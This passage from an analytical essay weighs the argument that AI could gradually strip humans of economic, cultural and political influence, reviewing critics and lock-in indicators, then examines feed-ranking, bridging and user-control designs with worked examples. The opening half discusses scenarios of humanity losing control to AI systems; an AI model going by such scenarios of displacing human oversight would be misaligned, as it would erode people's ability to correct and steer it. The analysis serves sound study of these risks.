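Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, make the case for this hypothesis. Their argument requires neither a sudden jump in AI's abilities nor an AI that tries to seize power. It has four main premises:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, attention and consent.
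2. AI reduces that need in the economy, in culture and in the state.
3. When people lose influence in one of these domains, they find it harder to resist losing it in the others.
4. The combined loss could become effectively irreversible.

The first premise concerns the influence people have because the economy and the state would stop working without them. People rarely use this influence on purpose, unlike explicit controls such as voting and choosing what to buy.

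Companies have to pay people because they need their labor. If AI does the work, including management, people lose both their wages and their say in companies' decisions. For example, if people do all the work at a port, a strike closes it. If machines later do 90% of the work, the same strike stops only a tenth of it, even though the workers have the same legal right to strike.

People have always written, chosen and repeated the stories and arguments that spread through a culture. AI can produce these in bulk, and could increasingly select and pass them on too. What spreads would then depend less on whether it benefits people, and some of it could exploit their weaknesses.

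The state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has a reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content. That reason weakens if AI companies supply most of the tax revenue and AI does most of the administration and policing. The result could be an efficient bureaucracy that citizens cannot steer.

### How a loss in one domain could spread

One possible loop runs through all three domains. Companies replace many of their workers with AI, so the government collects less tax on wages and more from a few AI companies, which makes ministers more reluctant to upset those companies. The same companies supply the systems that write and rank much of the news, which comes to present automation as normal and restrictions on it as a threat to prosperity. Fewer voters then ask for restrictions, ministers have less reason to propose them, and companies replace more workers.

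This is a reinforcing loop, but whether it runs away depends on how fast people can recover what they lose. As an illustration, suppose we could measure lost influence in points. Each year, people win back 20% of what they have lost in each domain, but every point lost in one domain costs them 0.15 points in each of the others. With two domains, the total loss changes each year by a factor of

1 − 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.95,

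so a loss of 10 points shrinks to about 6 in ten years. With three domains, each point does damage in two other places. The factor becomes 1.10, and the same loss grows to about 26 points. If people organise and win back 35% a year instead of 20%, the factor for three domains falls to 0.95 and the loss shrinks again.

Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect losses of human influence to spread between domains, but their conclusion also requires the losses to spread faster than people recover from them. Nobody has measured either rate for a real society.

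### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

The first premise rests mainly on history. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, argues in an interview with Robert Wiblin that Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries because they needed them. Strikes show directly that being needed gives people bargaining power, but it is harder to show that need explains most of what governments do for people. For example, governments pay pensions to people who will never work again, though pensioners can vote and have relatives who work.

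Countries with large oil revenues offer a rough comparison, since their governments depend less on taxing workers. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil and remained a democracy, while Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy. The effect of a government needing people less may therefore depend on the institutions a country already has.

Kulveit and colleagues assume that today's institutions broadly produce what people want, but this is disputed. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy issues from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. Other scholars may interpret those data differently. If Gilens and Page are right, Americans have less influence to lose than Kulveit and colleagues assume, but also weaker means of defending it.

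Subramanyam Sahoo's 2026 paper *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment* adds declining skill to the argument. People delegate because AI is more efficient, their own abilities decline, and they become less able to resist further delegation. The argument assumes that this loop operates across whole societies, but experiments have not yet established it even in individuals.

The economist Tyler Cowen raises a more basic objection in *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), asking when humans were ever in control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests an answer. Humanity has no central authority and no agreed goals, so control at that scale can only mean a collective capacity to set goals and later change them. People can have more or less of this capacity without anyone being in charge. For example, they used it to abolish slavery, even though nobody controlled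 the world economy.

### Does AI reduce the need for people?

AI already reduces the need for some human work, such as doctors' reading of scans in the Swedish breast-cancer screening trial. This supports a mild form of the second premise, but people can hand over a task without losing control of it. A hospital that lets AI read scans under its doctors' supervision can take the work back if the doctors keep the skill. The strong form of the premise, in which companies and governments hardly need people at all, depends on systems that nobody has built.

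People's values could lose influence before that point. Sharma and colleagues expect humans to compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with AI alone. If people on those teams let the AI make value judgements for them, and the teams win because they are cheaper or more capable, important work could come to reflect human values less, even while a person still held every job. Sharma and colleagues' study of chat conversations found that some people defer to AI in this way, but it did not test whether such teams win.

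### Could people keep control through ownership and law?

One objection is that people don't need to work to have power, because they could own the machines, tax them and vote on how to regulate them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, argues that in a future where AI-run corporations control much of the economy, humans will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. Governments could tax the corporations and pay the proceeds to people who lose their jobs. Such taxes might do less economic harm than taxes on people, since AIs may have no clear preference for leisure over work.

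These protections all depend on the state. A worker whose savings are stolen can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or public payments relies on the government to enforce her property rights or keep paying her. The second premise gives reasons governments might become less willing to do either. Ownership is therefore a weaker safeguard if people lose political influence at the same time, as the third premise predicts.

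Duvenaud also compares future human owners to a king who formally owns everything but has little freedom to act. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but he does not decide how to spend it. In the capability approach's terms, such an owner has a formal opportunity but not a real one. Duvenaud does not consider disempowerment inevitable. He accepts that property rights might survive, partly because supporting humans would cost a vast machine economy very little.

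The comparison with kings also weakens the idea that power would slip away quietly. Parliament's supporters fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688 after another confrontation. English kings still lost power, but they noticed and resisted, so "gradual and peaceful" describes their decline poorly.

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. He argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so an AI that reliably acted on their behalf might give them more effective control over their circumstances. This is a good reply to anyone who treats all delegation as disempowerment, but it leaves open whose behalf the AI acts on. An AI that faithfully serves a ministry's interests could still leave both the minister and the citizens with little to do except approve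 its decisions.

Freedom also has a process aspect, which the authorities violated when they ordered Natasha to go out. People who choose to delegate, and can change their minds, keep much more of this freedom than people who get the same good results from a system they cannot refuse.

### Rivalry and resistance

Cowen doubts that AIs would ever act together against humans. He points out that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but societies rarely unite in this way. Chinese and American AIs seem unlikely to collude, and people were already copying the Chinese model DeepSeek for small sums in 2025. He therefore expects AI ownership to be fairly decentralised, with "checks and balances forever".

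This is persuasive against a worldwide AI cartel, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not need one. Even if competition lets people choose among AI systems, it may not leave them the option of doing without AI. The two employers who adopted the same hiring algorithm each did so to get ahead of the other, and both ended up worse off. Similarly, a company that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't, and Duvenaud suggests that governments that respect civil liberties could fall behind governments that restrict them.

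Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the most detailed criticism of the third premise. He argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes the problem worse and treat people largely as onlookers. In the points illustration, this would be like setting the annual recovery at zero. He expects organised resistance, of the kind seen when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

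Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but assume that governments with AI-enhanced security forces could contain it. That assumption depends on technology that does not fully exist yet. But Jedlička's historical cases do not show that resistance succeeds, and he acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also expects some people to side with AI companies because their livelihoods depend on those companies. Resistance would then be one side of a political conflict whose outcome nobody can predict from the technology alone.

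Jedlička adds that expectations about AI can cause upheaval before the technology arrives. He calls this a "social singularity", in contrast to the technological singularity, a hypothetical threshold in AI development. Warnings about disempowerment could therefore turn out wrong because they frighten people into preventing it, just as the app's prediction of light traffic causes a jam. They could also discourage people from acting by making disempowerment seem inevitable.

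He is even more convincing about differences between countries. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws, labour protections and relations between government and business, so the same technology may lead to different outcomes, as in Lempert's two scenarios. These differences make a loss of influence that is both global and permanent less likely. If people in one country kept control, other countries could copy it, provided it could withstand competition from countries where people had lost control.

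### Large models as cultural and social technologies

Another objection is that the argument gives AI too independent a role. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number. A large model similarly condenses a vast body of human writing and images, and can rearrange it in new ways. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application indirectly draws on thousands of earlier applicants' letters.

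On this view, the political questions about AI are familiar ones about who owns it, who benefits and who can organise to change it. Societies responded to print with editors, peer review and libel law, and to markets and banks with financial regulators and deposit insurance. Farrell and colleagues stress that these institutions worked unevenly, needed constant revision and came about only through sustained effort.

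The comparison gives some reason for optimism, but adaptation sometimes comes only after serious harm. The United States introduced federal deposit insurance in 1933, after thousands of banks had failed. Learning from a disaster helps only if people still have the power to act afterwards, so the history of earlier technologies is not enough to settle the fourth premise.

It is also unclear how far the comparison extends. Markets and bureaucracies have always needed people to run them, and an official can refuse an order or leak a document. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI would remove this dependence. Farrell and colleagues wrote about the large models of early 2025, which they considered fundamentally different from intelligent agents. They left hypothetical future agents for a separate debate. The comparison with a library catalogue would fit less well if companies let AI run whole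 projects, though the questions about ownership and benefit would remain.

### What would make the loss irreversible?

The fourth premise has the least evidence behind it. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence and why regaining it would be hard, but influence that is hard to regain could still be regained. No historical case comes close to a permanent loss of influence by all of humanity, so the premise has to rest on reasoning about future systems.

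Entrenched arrangements can also give way. Jedlička notes that the United States had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges before its Civil War. The market had not produced a common standard, and each railway had a strong reason to keep the track and trains it had already paid for. According to Jedlička, the political shock of the Union's victory sped up the adoption of a common gauge.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider humanity permanently disempowered only if it has lost meaningful influence over its long-term future and has no realistic means of restoring it. This could happen even if people were alive and prosperous, so measures of income or satisfaction would not detect it. Extensive delegation does not qualify if people still have effective decision rights, can replace the system, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement.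 Sienicki and Sienicki also insist that each step in an argument about disempowerment needs its own evidence. For instance, figures showing that companies delegate more do not show that they are unable to stop.

The difference between a harmful decline in human skill and lock-in is often how long people would need to take back the work. Suppose a tax office needs 18 months to train enough staff to work without its AI, but the government can manage for only three months without revenue. People could regain the skill, but the government can't survive the wait, so it is locked in. If the office keeps enough trained staff to take over within two months, switching off the AI is expensive but possible.

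The following signs would help tell the two apart. The first three apply Sienicki and Sienicki's conditions, and the fourth follows from the problem of competition.

| What to check | Sign of a reversible decline | Sign of lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rights | Officials overrule the AI and the decision changes | Officials may overrule it, but their orders have no effect |
| Replacement | Staff have recently run the service without it | Nobody could restore the service before serious harm occurred |
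| Revision | Voters, courts or regulators have changed how organisations use it | New laws pass, but the state cannot enforce them |
| Competition | Some companies or countries do without it and survive | Anyone who gives it up alone fails, and agreements to give it up together collapse |

One organisation can show every sign of lock-in while society remains free to change. If a hospital can't work without its AI, patients can still go elsewhere and parliament can still regulate it. Lock-in for humanity would require these signs in many institutions and countries at once, including the institutions that would normally correct the others.

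Davidson asks whether people could simply respond to these problems as they emerge. That works if the signs appear while people can still act on them. In the points illustration, a loss of 10 points becomes 9.5 after one year if it is going to shrink and 11 if it is going to grow, a difference that would be easy to miss in any real measure of influence. Some signs are easier to check early. For example, a tax office can switch off its AI for a week and record which tasks its staff cannot do. It is harder to check whether a government can still enforce a law against its largest taxpayers, because the test requires a law they oppose.

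## What can designers change in rankings, defaults and controls?

Most of the feedback loops described so far depend on decisions a company could reverse, such as what its ranking is designed to maximize, whose approval counts, which data its algorithms learn from, and what people see if they never open the settings. Reversing a decision doesn't always undo its effects, as the accounts people followed on X suggest, but a better decision at the start can prevent them. Each change has a drawback, usually lower engagement, less data or more work for users.

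### Ranking by what people say they want

In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply or linger for two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether this ranking matched what people said they wanted in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

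The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly more overall (0.06), but liked its political tweets less (−0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm kept people on the site longer, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets users wanted.

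Milli and colleagues then simulated an alternative feed by scoring each user's roughly 20 tweets by her answers (1 for yes, 0 for indifferent, −1 for no) and keeping the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. It showed her less hostility towards her own side but about as much towards the other side. A ranking like this could give each user more say over her own feed without helping people who disagree to live together.

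A small change to how the rule broke ties avoided much of this problem. Many tweets tie because there are only three possible answers. If a user wants to see 14 of her 20 tweets and the feed has ten places, the tie-breaking rule decides which four to drop. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets that weren't hostile to the other side, instead of at random, hostility in the feed fell sharply and users did not see more tweets from their own side.

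The engagement algorithm had picked about half of the 20 tweets, so civil tweets from political opponents may have been scarce. A platform has far more posts to choose from, but it gets far fewer answers because most users rarely fill in surveys or press a "not interested" button. It would have to predict what people would say from the few who respond, who may be unusual. Nobody used the simulated feed, so the study can't show how people would have behaved after a month of it.

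### Moving hostile posts down

Another approach is to keep the engagement ranking and demote one kind of post. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X without the company's help in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024). Their browser extension intercepted each participant's feed, and a language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. The idea of including such attitudes in a ranking's goal came from *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023).

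The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024. After three days with their normal feeds, some had hostile posts pushed far down their feeds for a week, which cut their exposure to those posts by 91%. In a parallel experiment, others saw 23% more hostile posts. Each experiment had a control group with unaltered feeds.

| Effect, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
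|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth towards the other party, while using X | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger while using X | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using X | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth, two degrees out of a hundred, to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. That comparison makes the change sound large, and the confidence intervals nearly reach zero. But the effects ran in opposite directions in the two experiments, as they should if the posts caused them. The differences in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, and nobody measured whether the change in warmth lasted.

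Switching X's whole algorithm on or off in 2023 did not change affective polarisation. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of those changes may cancel out. This experiment changed only the posts most likely to make people dislike one another.

It is uncertain whether showing people fewer hostile posts reduces their engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect and expect any effect to be small. Still, people who saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. Chance could explain both differences, but a company that depends on engagement would want a larger test before assuming the change does not reduce it.

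Users would also have no say in this kind of change, even if they approved of the result. Three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. They had consented to an experiment, but ordinary users would not know that a model was demoting some political speech or who had chosen the eight attitudes.

### Counting approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging ranking orders content by approval from people who usually disagree with one another, so a company doesn't have to decide which opinions are harmful. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where users write notes that add context to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X displays a note only if its score is high enough. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) points out that the scoring rule therefore also determines which contributors influence public debate.

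Counting votes would let the larger side win. The algorithm instead predicts each rating, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), with an equation set out in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026):

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is the overall average, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is. The last term is the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's, which is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The algorithm works out the viewpoints from the ratings, without data on anyone's politics, because people who tend to agree about notes end up with similar values. X publishes a note if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40.

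Suppose *μ* is 0.3, all raters are equally generous (*i*ᵤ is zero), and raters on the left have a viewpoint of −1 and those on the right +1.

- **Note A** points out that a photograph is ten years old. Both sides rate it 1, so 0.3 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ and 0.3 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ must both equal 1. That gives *i*ₙ = 0.7 and *f*ₙ = 0, and X publishes the note.
- **Note B** calls a tax policy a failure. The right rates it 1 and the left rates it 0, so *i*ₙ = 0.2 and *f*ₙ = 0.5. The note stays hidden.

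The sizes of the two groups don't affect *i*ₙ in this simplified version. If 900 of 1,000 raters are on the right, note B has 90% approval, but *i*ₙ is still 0.2 because the model attributes the approval to shared viewpoints.

If nobody on the left rates note B, the only requirement is that *i*ₙ and *f*ₙ add up to 0.7, and many combinations fit. The algorithm selects one by penalising large values, with a weight of 0.15 on the square of *i*ₙ and 0.03 on the square of *f*ₙ. The combination with the lowest penalty is *i*ₙ = 0.12 and *f*ₙ = 0.58, so unanimous praise from one side is not enough either. In practice, the penalties also lower the other scores somewhat. *Birdwatch* (2022), which describes the program under its original name, also concludes that a note needs helpful ratings from people with a range of viewpoints.

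*Two Fault Lines* (2026) fitted a version with two viewpoint axes to X's public data. A note's helpfulness score separated published notes from rejected ones, but its position on the main axis did no better than chance. This is partly by design, since X publishes notes according to that score. But it suggests that the published notes do not simply come from one side. If raters also disagree along a second axis, a rule that uses only the main one could publish notes that satisfy left and right while dividing people in some other way.

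Agreement between the two sides doesn't guarantee that a note is accurate. A false note could be published if both sides believed it, and one side could block an accurate note that embarrassed it. Published notes do seem to be accurate on at least some subjects. A 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA found that about 97% of a sample of notes on Covid vaccines were accurate, though that figure doesn't cover accurate notes that stayed hidden.

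Community Notes is weaker on coverage and speed. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90% of notes never reached the public. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) estimated that a note cut later reposts by about 46%, but reposts over the post's whole life by only about 12%, because much of the sharing happened before the note appeared. The delay is partly due to the algorithm's need for ratings from both sides. In the program's early data, half of all notes had four ratings or fewer.

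Community Notes attaches labels to posts and does not order a feed. A feed ranked by a similar bridging score would give writers a reason to persuade people outside their own camp, which engagement ranking on X does not. It could also give a low rank to a complaint that matters to a small group but annoys everyone else. A bridging score therefore seems safer as one factor in a ranking than as the only one.

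### What the system learns from

A company can also leave its objective alone and change the data. In the first version of the cooking-and-boxing feed, cooking eventually filled the whole feed. If the company reserves a tenth of the feed for random videos, split evenly between the two subjects, cooking settles at 77%. The viewer then finishes about 58 videos in every 100 instead of 60.

The company could go further and learn only from the random videos. Cooking and boxing get equal exposure in those slots, so the finish rates of 60% and 50% measure her tastes fairly. The personalised part of the feed would be 55% cooking and stay there. This breaks the loop completely, for the same reason that the filter on police records did. The company would lose a little more engagement and nine tenths of the data, which a large platform can spare more easily than a small one.

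Random exploration is less attractive when a mistake can do serious harm, as with a bad loan that ruins a borrower, than when it only wastes a few seconds, as with an unwanted boxing video. Exploration also needs to reach people the system has misjudged, as the sleep reminders seem to have done by accident.

Discounting old behaviour helps people whose interests have changed. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness because a friend is being tested for it. The tests are reassuring and she loses interest, but her feed keeps showing her the subject. If she viewed nothing else during those weeks and never returns to the subject, how long it stays in her feed depends on how fast the system discounts old data.

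| Time for old data to lose half its weight | Illness in her profile after two weeks | Four weeks later | Twelve weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 75% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 70 days | 13% | 10% | 6% |

When a recommender quickly discounts a user's past activity, a subject she worries about briefly can dominate her feed and then disappear. Discounting more slowly makes the feed less reactive but keeps the subject there for months. Neither rate is right for every user, and fast discounting can also speed up a runaway feedback loop, as it did in the simulated police patrols.

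A reset clears what a recommender has learned about a user all at once. Instagram lets users reset their recommendations, but the system then starts personalising again from what they do next. If the algorithm and the user's tastes are unchanged, the feed should return to where it was. A reset does more when the earlier feed resulted from an accident or when the user has changed. Instagram's reset also leaves followed accounts in place unless the user chooses to review them.

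Platforms are also adding new kinds of data. Since December 2025, Meta (2025) has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise content and advertisements in most regions. These conversations may reveal intentions that viewing time cannot. But platforms still have to interpret them, because someone who asks a chatbot about an illness is not asking to see it in her feed.

### Defaults, friction and stopping points

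Defaults matter because many people never change them, even if they would have chosen something else. YouGov's 2026 poll, *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, found that 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Yet 76% of the X users Gauthier and colleagues recruited in 2023 were on the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The gap is only suggestive, because the two surveys covered different people, and people may like the idea of a chronological feed more than using one.

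The heaviest users in the poll leaned the other way, with 44% preferring the algorithm and 38% chronological order. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that regular users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it, which would be a preference shift. But a single poll can't separate this from other explanations. People who already like algorithmic feeds may spend more time on them, and heavy users may also differ in other ways, such as age, which was strongly related to preferences.

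Australia's government has moved towards making chronological feeds the default. Hutchinson (2026) suggests in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that this may serve as a trial for other countries. The change would probably affect new users more than existing ones, who may already follow accounts the algorithm suggested. It could also have side effects, such as the extra untrustworthy content that appeared in Facebook's chronological feeds in 2020.

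Research on nudges gives some idea of how much to expect from such changes. A nudge steers people by changing how options are presented, without forbidding any or changing their costs much. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of a group to about the 67th percentile. That average may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. If 100 teams test a useless nudge, about five will get a significant result by chance, and a reader who sees only those five will think it works.

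*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier et al., 2022) reanalysed the same data and found a corrected average effect of 0.04, which moves an average person only to about the 52nd percentile. Results varied widely, so some nudges may work well even if the average effect is close to zero. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoided publication bias by including every trial run by two large American nudge units, published or not. Nudges in these trials raised the targeted behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals.

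The lower figures are more believable, but they don't show how strong a feed's default is, because they average defaults together with letters, reminders and information. A platform also applies a nudge many times a day. A shift of 1.4 percentage points among 100 million users is 1.4 million people, and a feedback loop may increase it.

Friction makes an action slower or harder, and a stopping point gives people an occasion to decide whether to continue. The strength of these measures seems to matter. The phone limits that reduced screen time were hard to override, whereas Meta's *User Control* describes its daily time limit as a reminder. Placement matters too. The sleep reminders seem to have backfired because they appeared inside the feed. Turning off autoplay puts the stop outside the ranking, and the next video doesn't play until the viewer asks for it.

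All of these designs influence people, so influence alone is not a reason to object to them. Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who developed the idea of nudging with the economist Richard Thaler, compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which suggests a route to the driver's own destination and lets her ignore it. He considers an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice. By that test, a default is usually acceptable if the company explains it openly and people can easily change it, but a cancellation page that relies on people giving up is not. Autoplay is harder to judge because it is visible and easy to stop but works mainly on viewers who aren't thinking about whether to keep watching.

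### When users give the algorithm instructions

In December 2025, Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm", first for its short videos in the United States. Users can see an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence their recommendations, ask for more or less of each, and add their own. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), the tool reached the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June, and a change made in one place now applies everywhere. Some posts also carry a label, such as "From Running", that names the interest behind the recommendation.

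Facebook followed in October 2026 with controls that accept requests in a user's own words. In *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026), Meta promises that recommendations will change within the same session. On Threads, another Meta service, users can make requests to the algorithm in a post. The head of Threads, quoted in Leech's *How to train your algorithm* (2026), says these requests are temporary and visible to others if the user's profile is public.

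These tools improve the information flow. Farah, the progressive Muslim who thought her feed reflected her own behaviour, might have seen "conservative Islam" on the list, removed it, and kept in touch with her relatives. But she would not have learned from the list that the topic was there because of her neighbourhood.

User controls leave the ranking's objective in place. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes a system that retrieves up to 1,500 posts, narrows them to 100, and orders those by the predicted chance of engagement such as likes and saves. Its predictions include whether a user will watch more than 95% of a video and whether she will click "Not interested", so the ranking does take account of dislike. On Facebook, Meta combines a user's written request with everything it has already inferred from her behaviour.

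Trattner asks what happens when an instruction conflicts with what the user does next. Meta did not explain in its Facebook announcement which one prevails, but an example shows why it matters. Suppose a woman asks for fewer disaster videos and more gardening. The model predicts that she will watch 70% of disaster videos and 30% of gardening ones. If her request halves the disaster score to 35 and leaves gardening at 30, disaster videos still rank higher. She then watches some of them because they are hard to ignore, and the model counts this as evidence that she wants them. If the request also raised gardening's score by half, to 45, gardening would rank higher, but only while the adjustment lasted. Social Media Today quotes Meta as saying that "Show More" and "Show Less" on Facebook's short videos change a video's score temporarily.

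A request therefore gives users less control when the system treats it as one more signal than when the system has to follow it as a rule. Meta offers some controls that are closer to rules, including a list of hidden words, a 30-day pause on suggested posts and a chronological feed, but they are blunt. Hiding the word "flood" would also hide a local flood warning, and pausing all suggestions also removes the gardening posts.

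Trattner proposes a compromise in which an explicit pause or removal would last for its stated time unless the user changes it, even if she reads a related article in the meantime. She should be able to suspend one inferred interest and keep the others, and the platform should tell her what will fill the space. A softer "show less" control could still adapt to her behaviour if its meaning was clear. Fixed pauses and removals would protect the desires she endorses from her own clicks, as the people who set binding limits on their phones were trying to do. They could also stay in force after she had forgotten them, so an occasional reminder of what she had excluded would help.

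It is unclear whether many people will use these tools. In June 2026, Social Media Today predicted that few would, because users want convenience, but it gave no usage data. It also quoted Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, as saying that following accounts had "quietly stopped working" as a way for people to shape their feeds once recommendations took over. Meta's announcements contain no figures on how many people have changed their topics or how different their feeds were a month later.

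Meta also has mixed incentives, since a control that worked too well might reduce the time people spend on its apps. A fair test would compare users who asked for less of a topic with similar users whose requests the system recorded but did not act on. The difference in what the two groups saw after a day, a month and a year would measure the control's effect. People who never open the menu would not benefit from even an effective control, so the default still has to be acceptable to them.

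## Can algorithms be built to help people decide for themselves?

Instagram's topic controls let users adjust the ranking to their interests, but Meta still decides what the ranking is meant to achieve. In *Bezos World Or Levelers*, Robert Lempert, who studies decisions under uncertainty, asks whether algorithms with different goals could help create a different kind of society. He complains that most policy debate just extrapolates current trends and tries to mitigate their problems.

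### Two scenarios for 2050

In the first scenario, "Bezos World", a few owners control the AI on which the economy depends. In the second, "Levelers", most people are independent proprietors, and AI helps them find one another so they can work together without a large company to organise them. The name recalls the Levellers of the English Civil War, who campaigned for wider voting rights and equality before the law. Neither scenario is a forecast.

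*Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?* (Parson, Lempert and colleagues, 2019) gives a historical reason to take the second one seriously. When modern markets first emerged, many people expected them to make society more equal as well as freer. Then industrial technology gave large firms an advantage, and capital became more concentrated. Unions and antitrust laws later restored some of the balance.

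AI might reduce the advantage of size. Today, a carpenter who wants to furnish a hotel may need a large firm to find her the hotel, an upholsterer and a haulier. Parson and colleagues imagine AI intermediaries through which people like her could post opportunities, find partners and agree on terms. But AI could also increase the advantage of size, since a matching service with many users tends to attract more.

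### A flood wall, planned two ways

Lempert connects the scenarios to two types of algorithm. A predict-then-act algorithm, such as engagement ranking, finds the best action under one accepted forecast. An agree-on-decision algorithm helps people with different aims and forecasts agree on a near-term step.

Suppose a town must choose how to protect itself from river flooding. The table gives the total cost of each option over 30 years, in millions of pounds, including flood damage.

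| Option | River stays as it is | Floods get worse | Most it can cost above the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| High wall | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Low wall that the town can raise later | 20 | 60 | 10 |

Landowners think there is a 10% chance that floods will get worse, and riverside residents think it is 80%. A predict-then-act algorithm needs one of these numbers as input. With the landowners' forecast, the expected costs are 19 for no wall, 24 for the low wall and 50 for the high one, so it recommends no wall. With the residents' forecast, the costs are 82, 52 and 50, so it recommends the high wall. The two sides therefore have to argue over the forecast before they can discuss the wall.

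An agree-on-decision algorithm can look for an option that does acceptably well in either future, without changing either side's forecast. The last column of the table shows one way to do this. The low wall never costs more than 10 million above the best option, and it costs each side little by its own forecast (5 million for the landowners and 2 million for the residents). The two sides can agree to build it now and raise it if the river passes a certain level.

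The method also allows for different aims. Of the low wall's 60 million cost in the worse future, only 5 million is damage and the rest is construction. If the residents count every pound of damage double, because flooding a home does more harm than the repair bill covers, the low wall costs at most 15 million more than the best option, compared with 30 million for the high wall and 150 million for no wall.

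This supports Lempert's claim because the low wall keeps a later choice open and nobody has to accept a forecast they don't believe. But a predict-then-act algorithm with a compromise forecast of 45% would also recommend the low wall, so the benefit may come more from how the town decides than from what it builds.

Whoever draws up the table also has a lot of power. If the council's engineers leave out the low wall, the same method recommends the high one, because its worst excess is 40 million instead of 50. If they leave out the worse future, it recommends no wall.

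Planners in many fields have used methods like this, which Parson and colleagues call robust and adaptive decision-making. This long record of use doesn't show that the methods gave the people affected more say than an ordinary forecast would have. Parson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet used the approach in AI, and they called its promise there "hopeful speculation".

### Polis and vTaiwan

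Letting everyone add to the list of options can weaken the engineers' control over it. Polis, an open-source consultation tool, shows participants short statements, such as "Dogs are more loyal", one at a time, and they choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit statements for others to vote on. The software groups people who vote alike and reports where the groups agree. It rewards agreement across groups much as bridging ranking does.

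Polis is best known for its use in Taiwan. The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* reports that after the mass protests of the 2014 Sunflower Movement, the government asked civic technologists for a way to consult the public at scale. The resulting process, vTaiwan, combined Polis with in-person meetings and was first tested in August 2015 on the question of how to regulate Uber. By vTaiwan's own account, quoted in notes on Scrapbox, more than 4,000 people took part in a four-week survey that set the agenda for a public meeting. Uber accepted the result, and the government promised to put the points of consensus into a new regulation.

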